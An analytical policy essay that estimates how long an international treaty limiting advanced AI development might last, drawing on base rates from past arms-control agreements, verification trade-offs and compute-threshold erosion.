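Governments have not yet agreed to limit the development of more capable AI. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says their summit produced no major breakthroughs. That week leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination on superintelligence, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026).

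In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. He also said the understanding had nothing to do with competition, in which he wanted American laboratories to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

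These steps are more like the hotlines between Washington and Moscow than a restraint treaty, but they could still be a beginning. Scher and colleagues describe a six-stage path that starts with joint declarations and secure communication channels and reaches negotiated limits only in the third stage.

### AI compared with the earlier cases

The 4.5% rate comes from four treaties on weapons that rivals valued, so it already reflects military value and distrust. Counting those factors again would make an AI agreement look too fragile. The table shows where AI differs from those four cases.

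| Trait | Most relevant history | Likely effect on the 4.5% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Military and commercial value | Antarctic mining ban, Montreal Protocol | Military value is already included, and commercial value raises it |
| Substitutes | Montreal Protocol | Lowers it slightly |
| Number of capable actors | INF Treaty | Raises it unless members can hold back outsiders |
| Speed of technical change | Washington Naval Treaty, Montreal Protocol | Raises it |
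| Time a defector needs | Washington Naval Treaty | Raises it, probably the most |
| Visibility of breaches | Washington Naval Treaty, BWC | Little change for large clusters, but raises it for research |

Battleships had little use outside navies, whereas advanced AI has both military and commercial uses, so a limit would cost the companies that sell it future income. By contrast, the Antarctic mining ban closed no mines, and the chemical companies bound by the Montreal Protocol had replacements to sell.

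AI has no full substitute in that sense, because a country that wants a superintelligent system for military advantage cannot get the same advantage from a weaker one. However, neither proposal would take away the AI that people already use, and Scher and colleagues would also allow safe specialised systems, such as those in self-driving cars. Companies could therefore keep earning money from existing models, which makes a halt easier to accept than an order to scrap warships, although it has the disadvantage of leaving the chips in place.

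Few countries could break out for now. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. The INF Treaty also faced competition from a country outside the agreement when China, which never joined, built missiles that the two members had given up.

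Members of an AI agreement would have a way to slow outsiders that Washington and Moscow lacked in the missile case. Advanced chips come from a concentrated supply chain, so the countries that control it could refuse to supply a state that stayed out. This would work only if the leading powers themselves stayed committed. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a review of security agreements, cites the American withdrawal from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal as an example of how much depends on a few important governments.

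Technical change is a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year as methods improve. If that continued, a model that needed 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty began would need about 1.2 × 10²² after four years. After five it would need about 4 × 10²¹, below the level at which the draft requires any approval. A country could then train an equally capable model without breaking the numerical limits.

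Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of normal progress. This is why they want to restrict research as well as chips. A research ban would slow the erosion if it worked, but it would be much harder to check than a limit on large computers.

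The Montreal Protocol offers a milder remedy, because its parties can tighten limits without ratifying a new treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that experts regularly revise the compute limit and lower it when a model matches earlier performance with less computation. Fauchet expects any standard agreed today to need revision within a year or two. At that pace, governments would have to renegotiate several times in a decade, and each revision would give an unhappy member another chance to object. Japan's dispute with the other naval powers grew this way, as each conference renegotiated the ratio.

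The time a defector needs to gain an advantage is probably the largest difference between past treaties and an AI agreement. Under the Washington treaty, the other powers had about five years' warning of an oversized battleship. Under an AI agreement that left chips in place, a country might need only months to gain an advantage. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so even a short secret effort could change who was ahead. Scher and colleagues say that if countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose not to propose this because it would also end the safe use of existing AI.

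### Checking compliance without revealing secrets

A government needs to know whether its rival is cheating, but the inspections that would tell it can also expose the rival's other secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out the discount on future gains, a deal that relies only on outside observation can hold if:

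(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not succeeded. S is the benefit that the deal creates and that its collapse would destroy. G is what the cheater gains from arming successfully, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying.

Suppose λ is 10%, τ is 50%, S is 10, G is 20 and k is 1. The left side is 5.5 and the right side is 1, so the deal holds. If G, the prize for success, rises to 100, the right side becomes 9 and the deal fails. To restore it, τ, the chance of detection, would have to rise from 50% to about 89%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a deal needs much better monitoring when the technology promises a decisive advantage.

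Better monitoring usually means more access, which can give an adversary information to use against the inspected state. Coe and Vaynman say Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the Gulf War because it feared that the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Naval powers in the 1920s did not need inspectors because they could count one another's battleships through espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

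Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have extended this argument to technologies with both civilian and military uses. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) uses their comparison of missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is easy to recognise from outside, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold unrelated trade secrets. The worst case is a technology that is both hard to tell apart from civilian equipment and used almost everywhere, because inspectors then need the most access and that access would reveal the most unrelated secrets. American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons ran into this problem from the late 1970s, since many ordinary spacecraft could also serve as weapons, and the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle.

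AI shares some features with both examples. A large training cluster is fairly easy to find because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power and cooling. It is harder to establish what the cluster is being used for. The same machines may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, and an inspector who checks a training run might learn about all of them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares military AI with biological weapons and says it is probably even harder to verify, partly because software is intangible.

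Daley describes how these problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival uncertain. Critics in the rival country cite this uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which make the first government more afraid of spying. In 1963, for example, Moscow offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and Washington wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which would have needed inspections. For AI, Daley proposes monitoring that can prove a chip stayed within the rules without revealing anything else, but says nobody knows whether it would work against a determined state.

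Inspectors need to catch cheating on an AI agreement while it is happening, which was less important for missiles. The United States had years to confront Russia over the 9M729 missile, and the Soviet Union could dismantle its illegal radar. But if inspectors discover a banned training run only after it ends, the country may already have copied the model, and inspectors could not be sure of finding every copy.

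Governments may become more willing to accept intrusive checks. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) judged that they would accept less intrusion for AI than they had for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a fairly low priority, but that the difference might shrink as the risks became more pressing. The AI dialogue between the United States and China suggests that the priority has risen, though talking about AI is a much smaller concession than admitting inspectors.

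### Can a treaty buy decades?

The ABM and INF treaties give some reason for optimism because each lasted about thirty years between enemies. An AI agreement that lasted as long could give researchers much more time to make AI safe. However, both treaties continued long after a serious breach, and an AI agreement might not survive one.

Optimists can answer that a shared danger changes what a cheater stands to gain. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. It also argues that, although arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, controls on superintelligence could work without an ideal balance between transparency and security. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, if both governments believe nobody could control a superintelligence, the gain from cheating (G) is zero or less, and the deal can hold with very little monitoring.

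That argument is strong only while both governments hold the belief. Progress in safety research could weaken the argument, because a government that thought it had learned to control superintelligence would expect to gain more from building it first. An agreement could therefore come under the most pressure just as it was achieving its purpose. Finke's plan would settle in advance the conditions for relaxing the limits, partly to manage that pressure.

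An AI treaty might last longer than the few years pessimists expect if the governments signing it had already let inspectors into their data centres. Rivals seldom reach agreements, mainly because monitoring is difficult, so governments that had accepted inspections would be unusually committed. Pessimists can point to the speed of technical change, the short time a defector would need, and two earlier agreements that were brief even without those problems. SALT I lasted five years and the London Naval Treaty six, but both ended on schedule. The argument from inspections would not apply to a weak treaty that governments signed because they could not agree on checks, as with the Biological Weapons Convention.

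A treaty can also outlast the unusual politics that produced it. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries. The INF Treaty depended heavily on Mikhail Gorbachev, yet it lasted more than 27 years after he left office.

A more basic objection is that the earlier cases are too different from AI to provide a base rate. Daley calls the analogy between arms control and AI "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements worked partly because each side accepted that the other could destroy it. If one country expects AI to give it a lasting monopoly on power, it has no similar reason to accept limits.

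This objection is a good reason to distrust a precise number but a weaker reason to ignore the record, because anyone who proposes a five-year or unlimited term already has some expectation of how long governments will cooperate. Starting from past treaties makes that expectation explicit and forces a forecaster to explain why AI should be different. The objection is strongest where AI could depart from the record suddenly. If one side came to believe midway through an agreement that it could win outright, the risk of withdrawal could jump within months, and an average from past treaties would not capture that.

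### A worked estimate

The example below starts from a rate of 4.5% a year, then halves and triples it. These multipliers are based on judgment because no data set determines them. Halving the rate assumes that the main powers share a serious fear of superintelligence, control the supply of chips and can update the limits easily. Tripling it assumes that research keeps eroding the limits, outsiders catch up, and a defector needs only months to get ahead.

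| Assumption | Hazard rate | Median life | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the starting rate | 2.25% a year | 31 years | 89% | 80% | 64% | 32% |
| Starting rate | 4.5% a year | 15 years | 80% | 64% | 41% | 11% |
| Three times the starting rate | 13.5% a year | 5 years | 51% | 26% | 7% | 0.1% |

The trait comparison shows more reasons to raise the rate than to lower it, so the bottom two rows are more plausible than the top one for an agreement that leaves large numbers of chips in place. The fifty-year figures in every row are weakly supported, because none of the four treaties used to estimate the starting rate lasted much beyond thirty years.

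The risk may also change over time. Suppose the rate stays at 4.5% for five years and then triples because better training methods have undermined the compute limit. The agreement would then have a 41% chance of lasting ten years instead of 64%, and an 11% chance of lasting twenty instead of 41%. An effective way of updating the limits would therefore be worth more than a longer formal term.

For Finke's five-year agreement, the 80% in the middle row may be too low, since great powers have usually waited for fixed terms to run out. Keeping limits in place after the fifth year would be harder, because binding limits have continued without a gap after only one in five such terms. Multiplying that rate by the 80% gives about a 16% chance that limits would still be in force in the seventh year. This estimate is very rough, because the only success was a single extension in 2021.

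All these estimates cover only how long an agreement stays legally in force. A secret breach could come much sooner, because a country could train a dangerous model in far less time than Russia needed to develop and deploy a missile.

The same calculation can start from the time researchers need and give the highest hazard rate an agreement could have. A 90% chance of lasting five years requires a rate of about 2.1% a year, slightly less than half the starting rate. A 90% chance of lasting twenty years requires about 0.5% a year, less than an eighth of the starting rate. Treaties open to nearly every state have had rates that low, but limits on weapons that rival powers valued have had much higher rates.
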